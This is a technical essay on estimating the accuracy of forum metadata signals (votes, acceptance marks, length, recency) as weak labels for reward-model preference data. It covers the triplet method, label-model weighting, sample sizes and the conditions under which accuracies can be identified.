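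The true quality of a Reddit post is unknown, so Stoddard tested the method on the music experiment. He fitted a similar model to the eight copies of the site that ranked songs by downloads. The model then predicted downloads accurately, apart from a constant factor, in a ninth copy that showed songs in random order without counts.

On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the subreddits. If quality and score are jointly normal after suitable rescaling, a labeling function that picks the higher-scoring article of a random pair picks the better one 69% of the time at a correlation of 0.54 and 80% of the time at 0.80. The invented 70% accuracy for votes is thus at the lower end of what Stoddard's results imply, even without requiring a minimum lead.

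That range may be optimistic for several reasons. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so a lucky run of votes can raise both. He also had to exclude articles that almost nobody saw. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. By this definition, a good article is also one that the site's voters like, whether or not it is correct. Stoddard later worked with Glenski and others on a game in which people judged 400 pairs of images without seeing their scores. According to Dev and colleagues' summary, Reddit scores did not predict those judgments very well.

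Reposts show the noise more directly, because the content stays the same while the score changes. Stoddard looked at YouTube videos with over a million views that became popular on Reddit's video forum in 2012, and found that 41% had already failed there at least once. This suggests that a high score is better evidence of high quality than a low score is of low quality, since a low score may only mean that few people looked. A vote function could therefore abstain when either answer has very few votes, even if the other has many.

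### Acceptance

A single person gives the acceptance mark, but she sees the same page as the voters, including the scores so far. Errors on answers posted after her decision may account for much of the signal's weakness. Suppose acceptance is right 75% of the time when the asker had both answers in front of her. Suppose too that in 40% of the pairs it covers, the other answer arrived after her decision. On those pairs acceptance carries no comparison, so let it be right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

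$$0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.65$$

which is the figure assumed in the running example. Abstaining on answers that came after the decision would raise the accuracy to 75% and reduce coverage by two fifths.

The person who asks a question also lacks some of the expertise needed to judge the answers. She can often tell whether a reply makes her problem go away, but not whether it is correct. Suppose a program refuses to connect to a server because the server's security certificate is invalid. One answer explains how to install a valid certificate, and another gives a one-line setting that turns off certificate checks. The second removes the error message within seconds, and she accepts it, although anyone who can intercept the connection could now impersonate the server.

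Other programmers with the same error message may upvote the one-line setting for the same reason. Votes and acceptance would then both favor the insecure answer, and a label model that treats them as independent would assign it a higher probability than either signal justifies.

Acceptance can also cause votes. Until 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page, whatever its score. If the Git question dated from that period, B would have been on top from its second day, and readers inclined to favor the first answer would have favored B. A's lead of 48 votes to 12 would then be stronger evidence for A than the same lead on a page sorted by votes, where it would have kept A on top.

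When Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers, the relation between votes and acceptance changed. Comparing similar threads from before and after the change could help show how many votes pinning added to accepted answers. Until that effect is known, a cautious developer would write separate vote functions for the two periods, so that the label model doesn't assign one accuracy to both.

### Length and recency

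A longer answer may cover more cases, explain more steps or warn of more risks, but it may also repeat itself or include irrelevant background, and the length function cannot distinguish useful additions from padding.

Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation between length and upvotes, but voters may themselves use length as a shortcut for judging quality, so the correlation is not independent evidence that longer answers are better. Dev and colleagues cite a study in which most Reddit users did not read the articles they voted on. Someone who skims a page of answers can still see which one looks thorough. Votes and length would then both favor a padded answer. But a long answer takes longer to write, so it tends to arrive later and miss some of the early votes. Voters could therefore favor length fairly strongly even though the overall correlation is weak.

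Recency and votes tend to err on different pairs. A late answer may correct the earlier ones, or it may only add a minor point because the main ones are taken, and the timestamp does not distinguish these cases. Older answers get more exposure, so when exposure gives the worse of two answers more votes, that answer is usually the older one, and recency favors the better one. On other pairs, the older answer has more votes because it is better, and only recency is wrong. The two signals therefore disagree more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

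Later edits affect the other signals too. If A's author rewrites it after a year, the dataset will pair the new text with the votes and acceptance that the old text received. An edit can make a wrong label right by fixing a mistake, or a right label wrong by introducing one. Where a site publishes its revision history, a developer can restore the version that most voters saw, or have the vote and acceptance functions abstain on heavily edited answers. Votes can also mislead when an answer hasn't been edited, because they stay in the total after the software changes and the answer goes out of date.

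### The main errors compared

A reward model can learn an error only if the text of the answers contains evidence of it. Padding is easy to recognize in the text, but the text contains little evidence of which answer was at the top of the page in its first week. Errors that two signals share also make both signals look more accurate than they are.

| Signal | Main error | Visible in the text? | Other signals affected |
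|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Early posting, high position or earlier votes create the lead | Mostly not | Acceptance, in the same direction; recency, in the opposite direction |
| Votes | Readers reward the author's badges | Only if the writing style reveals the author | Acceptance, probably |
| Acceptance | The better answer arrived after the asker's decision | Mostly not | Votes, in the same direction; recency, in the opposite direction |
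| Acceptance | The answer removes the immediate problem but is wrong or unsafe | Yes, to a reader with enough expertise | Votes |
| Length | Padding counts as quality | Yes | Votes, if readers reward length |
| Recency | A newer answer is no improvement | Only through clues such as version numbers | Votes and acceptance, in the opposite direction |

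## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If votes and acceptance were both coin tosses, they would pick the same answer in half of all pairs. Under conditional independence, any agreement beyond that must come from the latent preference, so it depends only on how accurate the two functions are. A single agreement rate can't distinguish one good and one poor function from two mediocre ones, but three functions have three agreement rates, which is enough to solve for their accuracies without any hand-labeled pairs.

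Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran used this idea in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) to estimate the error rates of online workers. Fu, Chen and colleagues extended it in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) to labeling functions that can abstain. They call it the triplet method and released it as a program called FlyingSquid.

### Three equations for three accuracies

Suppose for now that no function abstains. Let $Y$ be the latent preference and $\lambda_i$ the output of function $i$, each either +1 or −1. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is the function's signed accuracy,

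$$a_i = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_i - 1$$

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect function.

Nobody observes $Y$, so nobody can compute $a_i$ directly. The table of outputs does give the agreement moment $m_{ij}$, the average of $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, which equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Since $Y^2 = 1$,

$$\lambda_i \lambda_j = (\lambda_i Y)(\lambda_j Y)$$

In words, two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one function's being right tells nothing about whether the other is right, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

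$$m_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

Number votes, acceptance and length 1, 2 and 3. The three equations are $m_{12} = a_1 a_2$, $m_{13} = a_1 a_3$ and $m_{23} = a_2 a_3$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels $a_2$ and $a_3$ and leaves $a_1^2$, so

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

The formulas for the other two functions follow the same pattern.

In the running example, votes are 70% accurate, acceptance 65% and length 58%, so the signed accuracies are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16. Votes and acceptance are both right on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of pairs and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%, so they agree on 56%. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

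| Functions | Agreement rate | Agreement moment |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and acceptance | 56.0% | 0.120 |
| Votes and length | 53.2% | 0.064 |
| Acceptance and length | 52.4% | 0.048 |

A developer who has only this table can work backwards:

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{0.120 \times 0.064}{0.048}} = 0.40 \qquad |a_2| = \sqrt{\frac{0.120 \times 0.048}{0.064}} = 0.30 \qquad |a_3| = \sqrt{\frac{0.064 \times 0.048}{0.120}} = 0.16$$

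Adding one and halving gives back 70%, 65% and 58%.

### Signs, abstentions and a fourth function

The square root does not determine the signs of the accuracies. Signed accuracies of −0.40, −0.30 and −0.16 would produce the same table, but they would mean that all three signals tend to favor the worse answer. Fu and colleagues offer two ways to choose the signs. If the developer knows the sign of one function's accuracy, the signs of the moments determine the rest. Otherwise, she can assume that the functions are better than chance on average and take the solution whose signed accuracies have a positive sum. In *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019), Xu, Ma and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every function is more than 50% accurate.

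That stronger assumption would be risky here, because recency could easily be worse than chance. If its accuracy were 45%, its signed accuracy would be −0.10 and its moment with votes would be −0.04. A developer who assumes votes are better than chance would then correctly conclude that recency is worse than chance. Trusting votes is reasonable because Stoddard's results implied that they are right 69% to 80% of the time, though the unlabeled pairs can't confirm that choice.

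Abstentions require only a small change to the algebra. If an abstention counts as 0, the average of $\lambda_i Y$ over all pairs is the function's coverage times its signed accuracy. The triplet formula recovers this product, and dividing it by the coverage, which is observable, gives the signed accuracy. Alternatively, the developer can compute each moment only on the pairs that both functions label. Both methods assume that a function's abstentions are unrelated to its accuracy and to the other functions' outputs. This assumption is doubtful on a forum, because the vote-based function abstains most often when the answers are close in quality.

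The method's performance depends on treating abstentions as abstentions. When Fu and colleagues replaced them with random labels, performance fell by 25.6 points on average.

With more than three functions, each function belongs to several triplets, and each triplet gives a separate estimate of its accuracy. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of these estimates, and found that using one randomly chosen triplet per function lowered performance by 23.8 points on average. If recency is only as accurate as a coin toss, its moments with the other functions are all close to zero. Using a triplet that includes recency to estimate the accuracy of votes then means dividing one near-zero number by another, so the result is mostly noise. The developer can first estimate the accuracies of votes, acceptance and length, then find recency's signed accuracy by dividing its moment with votes by 0.40.

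### Randomizing the order of each pair

So far, each function has been equally accurate whether the first or the second response is better. This may not hold when a dataset is in its original order. Suppose the older answer always comes first and is better in half of all pairs. Older answers get more exposure, so votes might be right in 85% of the pairs where the older answer is better but only 55% of the pairs where the newer answer is better. Votes then have an error rate of 15% when the true label is +1 and 45% when it is −1.

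The remedy is to toss a coin for each pair and swap the responses if it lands heads. The better response is then equally likely to be first or second, whatever the original order, so the class balance is exactly one half. A swap reverses both the latent preference and the output of every function that compares the two responses, so it doesn't change whether a function is right. Since each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, a function's error rate is the same for both true labels. In the example, it is 30%, the average of 15% and 45%.

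Preference pairs have an advantage over many other weak supervision problems because randomizing the order within each pair makes the class balance known to be 50%. FlyingSquid needs the class balance as an input. Xu and colleagues, who labeled passages as relevant or irrelevant to a question, had to assume that 1% were relevant in one dataset, 0.2% in another and 0.1% in a third. Haddad and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Learning More From Less* that error rates defined separately for each class don't carry over directly to pairs, because a pair's label depends on its order. Once the order is random, one error rate per labeling function is enough.

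However, randomization doesn't change the agreement moments, because a swap reverses both outputs and leaves their product the same. If acceptance, like votes, is more accurate when the older answer is better, the two will still agree more often than their average accuracies imply. Their errors then share a cause, the difference between older and newer answers, and the triplet formula wrongly counts the extra agreement as accuracy.

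### Turning accuracies into labels

To combine the outputs on a pair, the label model gives each function a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$w_i = \log \frac{\text{accuracy}_i}{1 - \text{accuracy}_i}$$

The weights are 0.85 for votes, 0.62 for acceptance and 0.32 for length. The log-odds that the first response is better are $w_1\lambda_1 + w_2\lambda_2 + w_3\lambda_3$, and a function that abstains adds nothing. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, as in the earlier Git question. The formula has no term for the prior log-odds because they are zero when the class balance is one half.

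When all three functions agree, the weights add up to 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. If no function abstains, there are only three other cases:

| Outputs | Share of pairs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 31% | 86% |
| Length differs from the other two | 25% | 76% |
| Acceptance differs from the other two | 22% | 63% |
| Votes differ from the other two | 22% | 52% |

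The majority is more likely right than wrong in every row, so weighting never overturns it. Adding two functions and a statistical model to the votes raises the share of pairs labeled correctly only from 70% to 71%.

The larger change is in the confidence attached to each label. A majority vote treats all four kinds of pair as equally certain, while the label model assigns the last kind a confidence of only 52%. Those pairs make up more than a fifth of the dataset, but at that confidence they have almost no influence on which response the reward model scores higher.

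Weighting would overturn the majority if the weight of votes exceeded the sum of the other two weights, which is 0.94. That would happen if votes were more than 72% accurate or length were less than 56% accurate, with the other accuracies unchanged. Both thresholds are close enough to the assumed values that a small estimation error could lead the developer to keep or overturn the majority wrongly. The harm would be slight, because near the threshold the two labels are about equally likely to be right.

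Abstentions give the weights more to do, since two functions that disagree produce a tie that a simple majority can't break.

Ratner and colleagues found that weighting helps most when the number of labels per example is moderate. If most examples have only one label, there are few conflicts to resolve. The majority is nearly always right when each example has a great many labels from functions that are better than chance on average. In five applications of Snorkel, with an average of 1.2 to 2.3 labels per example, weighting improved label accuracy by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points, including ties that it broke correctly. A forum dataset in which votes cover 60% of pairs, acceptance 20% and length nearly all has about 1.8 labels per pair, which is within that range.

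Results from search are similarly uneven. Xu and colleagues trained a model to rank passages, using labels that combined four automatic measures of relevance. On questions about insurance, the model's top passage was relevant 28.8% of the time when the measures were combined with learned weights, and 23.3% when they were combined by majority vote. On the two other datasets, the two methods gave almost identical results.

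Haddad and Ghosh worked with pairs, as a preference dataset does. They turned four search algorithms into functions that output +1, −1 or 0 for an ordered pair of documents, and fitted the label model with Snorkel. For the query "town of davie post office", the label model gave a probability of about 50% to a pair of documents that were both about people named Davie. A ranking model trained on these probabilities scored 0.289 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.261 for one trained on the firm labels of the best single algorithm. The two models also used different training penalties, so the probabilities may not account for the whole difference. Majority-vote labels did about as well as the single algorithm's labels.

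### How many pairs the estimate needs

In the running example, acceptance and length agree on 52.4% of pairs, and the method depends on distinguishing that from 50%. An agreement moment is an average of numbers that are each +1 or −1. When the moment is small, the standard error of this average over $n$ independent pairs is close to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the standard error to be 10% of the moment,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.1\, m \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{100}{m^2}$$

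For the smallest moment in the example, 0.048, this gives about 43,000 pairs. The developer would need about four times as many to be 95% confident of being within 10%.

To turn this into a standard error for each accuracy, she has to account for correlations between the three agreement rates. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar et al., 2014) explains that if two workers agree on a task, both are more likely to be right, so each is more likely to agree with a third. With these correlations included, 43,000 pairs give standard errors of about 1.2 percentage points for the accuracy of votes, 0.9 for acceptance and 0.5 for length.

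About 1,400 hand-labeled pairs would measure the accuracy of votes equally well, so one labeled pair is worth roughly 31 unlabeled ones for this purpose. The factor is about 17 for acceptance and 5 for length. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that when the label model is correct, labeled data are worth a constant factor more than unlabeled data, however much there is of either. Unlabeled data are cheaper even at these ratios because forum pairs cost almost nothing, though at Lambert's prices the 1,400 labels would cost only $1,400 to $14,000.

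The requirement grows quickly as the functions get weaker. If all three have the same accuracy, each moment is the square of the signed accuracy, and the number of pairs depends on its fourth power:

| Accuracy of all three functions | Agreement moment | Pairs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 3,800 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 62,000 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 52.5% | 0.0025 | 16 million |

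Halving the distance between the functions' accuracy and 50% multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 16. In the last row, 43,000 pairs would be useless, because the standard error would be about twice the moment. The 5.8 million Stack Exchange pairs that Askell and colleagues built would be ample for the running example but not for three functions with 52.5% accuracy.

A better method would not remove the need for data. Fu and colleagues proved that their estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that no other method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor when the functions are independent and never abstain. Their upper bound on the error also has the fifth power of the weakest function's signed accuracy in its denominator, so a nearly random function makes the guarantee nearly worthless. This worst-case bound is much more pessimistic than the calculation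 above, but both give a larger error as a function's accuracy approaches chance.

A forum dataset needs more pairs than the table lists, because not every pair has both labels. If acceptance labels 20% of pairs and length labels nearly all of them, a dataset needs about 215,000 pairs to yield 43,000 with both labels.

The lack of independence between pairs from one thread raises the number too. If a dataset has $k$ pairs per thread, and the products $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ within a thread have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number rises by a factor of

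$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Kumar and colleagues set a limit of five pairs per thread. With five pairs per thread and a correlation of 0.5, a value made up for illustration, the factor is 3, which raises the 43,000 pairs to about 130,000. Taking one pair from each thread avoids the problem but discards data. A developer who keeps more than one pair per thread can estimate the standard error by repeatedly drawing whole threads at random and recomputing the accuracies.

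### Other ways to estimate the same accuracies

Dawid and Skene's procedure, now known as expectation-maximization, starts from guessed accuracies and alternates between two calculations. It computes the probability that each response is better, then treats these probabilities as labels and takes the rate at which each function matches them as that function's new accuracy. In the running example, one round changes a guess of 60% for all three functions to 61.0% for votes, 60.8% for acceptance and 60.2% for length. The order is already right, but the values are still far from 70%, 65% and 58%.

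Each round of expectation-maximization makes the observed outputs at least as probable under the model as before, and the rounds continue until the accuracies stop changing. With three functions, no abstentions and random order, the final answer should match the triplet method's. There are only four patterns of agreement, and their shares must add up to one, so three accuracies are just enough to reproduce the shares exactly. With more functions the two methods can differ, because expectation-maximization fits all the outputs together, while the triplet method uses three functions at a time.

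The original Snorkel also looked for the accuracies that make the outputs most probable, but it used repeated random sampling to find them, which was slow. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sampling with a method that inverts the matrix of covariances between the functions' outputs. If two functions are conditionally independent given the latent label, their entry in the inverse is the product of two numbers, one for each function, because it reflects only their separate links to the label. The method finds the numbers that best reproduce all these entries and calculates the accuracies from them. It ran over 100 times faster than sampling, and it can leave out the entries for functions that the user knows to be dependent.

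FlyingSquid is even faster, because the triplet formula needs only averages and a square root. On three standard weak supervision tasks it took 0.01 to 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 7.5 seconds for the matrix method, and the final models scored 0.5 to 4.9 points higher. With four metadata signals, all of these methods are fast enough. The triplet method is attractive here mainly because a developer can check every step by hand and see which agreement rates an estimate depends on.

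A thread with several answers could supply a full ranking instead of separate pairs. Labels estimated one pair at a time can contradict each other, for example by placing A above B, B above C, and C above A. No set of scores can satisfy all three. Shin and colleagues avoid such cycles by estimating the accuracy of whole rankings.

They first write each ranking as a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pair of items. In the Git thread, ordering the answers by votes gives A, C, B. For the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C, this becomes +1, +1, −1. Ordering them from newest to oldest gives C, B, A, or −1, −1, −1. The two lists differ in two places, and this count is the distance between the rankings. The triplet method works on each position in the list across many threads, just as it does for single pairs.

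The label model assumes that a source becomes exponentially less likely to produce a ranking as its distance from the true one grows:

$$P(\text{ranking} \mid \text{true ranking}) \propto e^{-\theta_i \times \text{distance}}$$

A large $\theta_i$ means that source $i$ is accurate, and $\theta_i = 0$ means that it ranks at random. The combined ranking is the one with the smallest total distance from the sources' rankings, with each distance multiplied by that source's $\theta_i$. Finding this ranking is computationally hard for long lists, but with five items a program can try all 120 orders.

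The general version of the method allows a source to have different error rates for different true labels, but it learns more slowly. Its error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. Votes, length and recency can rank a whole thread, but acceptance only picks out a winner, so a function that abstains on the remaining pairs represents it more naturally than a full ranking does.

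Shin and colleagues tested the approach on films, using the average rating on one website as the true ranking. With three other sites' ratings as sources, the trained model's average distance from the true ranking (lower is better) was 0.227 with both learned and equal weights. They then added three poor sources based on popularity, revenue and the number of votes a film had received. The distance rose to 0.250 with equal weights and 0.244 with learned ones, so learning the weights prevented only part of the increase that leaving out the poor sources would have avoided. One possible reason is that popularity, revenue and vote counts all depend on how many people saw a film, so the three sources would tend to agree even when they were wrong.

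## When the accuracies can be identified

The triplet method recovered 70%, 65% and 58% because no other accuracies fit the three agreement rates, apart from their mirror images below 50%. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain the idea by asking whether someone who knew that distribution exactly could work out the hidden quantities. If not, more data won't help, although it does shrink the sampling errors described in the previous section.

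For votes, acceptance and length, identification depends on four conditions, in addition to the known class balance that comes from randomizing the order of each pair:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| At least three signals carry information about the preference | Many sets of accuracies fit the same agreement rates |
| The signals err independently, given the preference | Useless signals produce the same data as useful ones |
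| The signals are better than chance on average | The method reverses the labels |
| Each signal is equally accurate on all kinds of pairs | A mix of easy and hard pairs makes the signals look more accurate |

### One signal

Once the order is random, a single labeling function outputs +1 half the time whether it is perfect or no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy cannot be identified from its outputs alone.

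The text of the answers adds some information, but not enough. Take all pairs in which one answer includes a worked example and the other doesn't, and suppose that votes favor the answer with the example in 70% of them. Let $p$ be the share of these pairs in which that answer really is better, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the probability that the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Then

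$$0.70 = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

An observed rate of 70% could come from a strong preference recorded with many errors ($p = 100\%$ and a flip rate of 30%), a weak preference recorded perfectly ($p = 70\%$ and no flips), or a combination such as $p = 75\%$ and a flip rate of 10%. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) gives a similar example in which the error rate depends on the true label. More data would make the estimate of the 70% more precise, but as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains, it would not separate the preference from the noise.

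An assumed formula can separate the flip rate from the underlying preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, A beats C with odds of 9 to 1. These odds are probabilities of 75%, 75% and 90%, which a flip rate of 10% changes to 70%, 70% and 82%. Without flips, two preferences of 70% would imply 84.5% for A over C, so under this model the 2.5-point difference is due to flips. But a curve that flattens slightly sooner than the logistic function would give 82% without flips, so the estimated flip rate is only as reliable as the assumed formula.

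### Two signals

In the running example, votes and acceptance agree on 56% of pairs. Many combinations of accuracies produce that rate, even if the two err independently:

| Accuracy of votes | Accuracy of acceptance | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 80% | 60% | 56% |
| 62% | 75% | 56% |
| 100% | 56% | 56% |

The data don't show which signal is better. If both are better than chance, each accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 100%. Assuming the two are equally accurate gives 67% for both, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

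A third signal helps only if it is informative. If recency is no better than a coin toss, it agrees with votes half the time regardless of how accurate votes are, so adding it rules out none of the four rows of the table.

### Independence

Suppose votes, acceptance and length reflect only how polished an answer looks, which is unrelated to its quality. They favor the more polished-looking answer in 70%, 65% and 58% of pairs, independently of each other. Each signal is then 50% accurate, but the agreement rates are the same as in the running example, so the triplet method would still give accuracies of 70%, 65% and 58%.

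With only three signals, the data can't expose this mistake, because three accuracies can reproduce the patterns of agreement exactly unless the formula gives an impossible result, such as an accuracy above 100%. A fourth signal makes a check possible, because under independence the agreement moments must satisfy

$$m_{12}\,m_{34} = m_{13}\,m_{24} = m_{14}\,m_{23}$$

If the fourth signal is recency and it is no better than chance, all three products are zero and the check is useless. Even an informative fourth signal would pass the check if, like the other three, it responded only to polish.

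Medical statisticians have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive diagnosis to compare them with. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, examined data on three hearing tests from 666 people whose true hearing status was known. A model that assumed independence, fitted without the true status, estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, when the real figure was 42%. For anyone with at least two positive tests, it put the probability of impairment at 78% or higher. Diagnosing everyone in this group as impaired would have missed 30% of the people with impaired hearing and wrongly flagged 42% of the others. These figures imply that only about 55% of the people flagged had impaired hearing.

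Fu and colleagues' method requires only that each signal have two partners such that all three err independently of one another, so some pairs of signals can be dependent. With four metadata signals, one of which may be no better than chance, there are few triplets to choose from.

### Better than chance

The assumption that the signals are better than chance on average, which rules out the mirror image, can be wrong. On questions about a popular myth, for example, votes might be right 30% of the time and length 42%, while acceptance is right 60% of the time because some askers checked the facts. The average is below 50%, so the method would report 70% for votes, 58% for length and 40% for acceptance. A reward model trained on the resulting labels would learn to give higher scores to answers that repeat the myth.

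If the myth questions are a small part of a large dataset, the average accuracy will still be above 50%, so the signs for the whole dataset will be correct. But the myth questions will have wrong labels because the accuracies differ across topics.

### Stable accuracy

Suppose half the pairs are easy, with one clearly better answer, and half are so close that every signal is a coin toss. On the easy pairs, votes are 90% accurate, acceptance 80% and length 66%. The averages over all pairs are 70%, 65% and 58%, as in the running example, but the estimates are not:

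| Signal | Easy pairs | Close pairs | True average | Triplet estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 90% | 50% | 70% | 78% |
| Acceptance | 80% | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| Length | 66% | 50% | 58% | 61% |

As with older and newer answers in the previous section, the signals are all more accurate on the same pairs, and the method counts their extra agreement as accuracy. Three signals with constant accuracies of 78%, 71% and 61% would produce the same data. The same problem occurs with diagnostic tests when they all detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives this as a common reason for independence to fail.

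Preference data probably violate the condition that error rates depend only on the true label. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two kinds of response pair. In one, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, so annotators will rarely disagree. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and people reasonably differ over which is better. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes the condition holds, on the grounds that earlier methods with this assumption worked in practice even where the rates may have varied.

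A developer who knows which groupings matter can estimate the accuracies separately for each site, topic or thread length. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that using a single set of error rates for two groups that differ leads to a minimum total error, which grows with the difference between the groups. But dividing the data too finely makes the sampling errors larger, because each group is smaller.

### Kruskal's theorem

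Three informative signals are enough to identify the accuracies under broader conditions than the triplet formula covers. Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem about three-way tables applies even when the class balance is unknown and each signal's error rate depends on the true label.

To apply it, write the output probabilities of each signal in a small table with one row per true label. For votes, the rows are:

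| True label | Output +1 | Output −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 70% | 30% |
| Second answer is better | 30% | 70% |

The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Here it is 2. For a coin toss, both rows would be 50% and 50%, and the rank would be 1. If there are $r$ possible true labels, the hidden probabilities are identifiable, up to swapping the labels, when

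$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2r + 2$$

With two labels, the right-hand side is 6, and three informative signals reach it exactly because each contributes 2. Replacing one of them with a coin toss lowers the sum to 5, which is too low. Two signals give only a two-way table, which more than one set of hidden probabilities can produce, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6.

Allman and colleagues extended the result to more than three signals by combining them into three groups and treating each group as one signal with many possible outputs. They also showed that identification can be *generic*, meaning that any parameter values for which it fails have zero probability of being chosen at random. They consider this sufficient for data analysis. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) uses the same grouping to prove generic identifiability for a weak supervision model with more than two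 classes. The exceptions still matter for metadata, because a recency function with 50.5% accuracy is technically informative but would need an enormous dataset.

The result also shows what it would cost to add a second hidden variable. Suppose a developer wants to model both which answer is better and which had more exposure. There are now four hidden classes, and Allman and colleagues' formula for two-valued signals,

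$$\text{signals needed} = 2\,\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$$

gives five signals instead of three. (The brackets mean rounding up.) Four signals can't be enough without further restrictions, because the model has 19 unknown probabilities and the data provide only 15 independent frequencies. Randomizing the order reduces these numbers to 9 and 7, which still leaves too many unknowns.

Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee identification either. Allman and colleagues describe an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three hidden classes and four two-valued signals. It has 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies, but infinitely many solutions. Their results also assume that the number of hidden classes is known, but a developer with forum data can only guess how many hidden causes there are.

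### Error rates for particular kinds of pairs

To find out which labels are likely to be wrong, a developer would need an error rate for each kind of pair, as defined by the text of the prompt and answers. Liu, Cheng and Zhang found that if the true label is uncertain given the text, three independent and informative labels per item, all with the same error rates, are necessary and sufficient to identify those rates.

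A small example shows why two are too few. Suppose several readers with the same error rates label pairs of one kind. These two situations give the same results for one or two readers:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A is really better | 50% | 80% |
| Reader is right when A is better | 80% | 70% |
| Reader is right when B is better | 60% | 80% |
| One reader prefers A | 60% | 60% |
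| Two readers both prefer A | 40% | 40% |
| Three readers all prefer A | 28.8% | 27.6% |

Two readers provide only two distinct equations for the three unknowns. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces the general proof. Randomizing the order doesn't remove an unknown here, because it balances the whole dataset but not the pairs of one kind.

Metadata signals fit this result poorly. The text of two answers fully determines the length signal, so within a narrow kind of pair it can't indicate which answer is better. That leaves votes, acceptance and recency, and recency's accuracy may be close to chance. Each pair also has only one vote count and at most one acceptance mark, so the developer has to pool similar pairs to obtain any frequencies.

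One way to pool is to borrow the labels of an item's two nearest neighbors, assuming that all three items have the same true label. In image classification, this assumption holds for more than 99% of items when similarity is measured with a model trained on clean labels, but for only about 80% when the model was trained on noisy ones, according to results that Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite. The assumption is likely to be harder to meet for preference pairs, because two answers to the Git question can differ by a single word in the command that determines whether the user's work is kept or deleted.

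Pan and colleagues conclude that error rates for individual items generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, and their method relies on a small set of clean labels.

### What the accuracies are about

Even when the mathematics works perfectly, it identifies a number without establishing what the number measures. The polish example was an extreme case. A more realistic version of the problem involves the effort that authors put into their answers, and the argument runs as follows:

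1. The label model uses only the table of outputs, and no column in the table records the preference.
2. Its formulas therefore give each signal's accuracy about whichever hidden variable explains the agreement, meaning the variable that leaves the signals' errors independent once it is fixed.
3. Authors who work harder on an answer tend to write more, attract more votes and solve the asker's problem. Suppose this is the only reason why the three signals agree.
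4. The hidden variable is then which author put in more effort.
5. The answer that took more effort is not always the better one.
6. The method therefore gives correct accuracies, but they are accuracies about effort and not about preference.

To convert accuracies about effort into accuracies about preference, the developer would need to know how often the answer with more effort is also the better one. If $c$ is twice that rate minus one, each signal's signed accuracy (twice its accuracy minus one) about preference is $c$ times its signed accuracy about effort. If the rate is 75%, $c$ is 0.5, and the accuracies fall from 70%, 65% and 58% to 60%, 57.5% and 54%. The outputs of the three signals don't depend on $c$, so they can't be used to estimate it.

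The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Some readers run the command before they vote, and vote based on whether it works, however long the author spent on it. If effort and quality both contribute to the agreement, in general no single variable makes the errors independent, and the estimate doesn't exactly measure either. This weakens the claim that the method measures effort, but it doesn't show that it measures preference.

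A developer might reply that effort is a fair proxy for preference, since people who take trouble over an answer usually write a better one, and any practical measure of preference is a proxy to some extent. The arithmetic partly supports this, because all the signed accuracies shrink by the same factor and the signals keep their order from best to worst. As long as effort and preference coincide more often than not, the answer that the label model favors is still more likely to be the better one.

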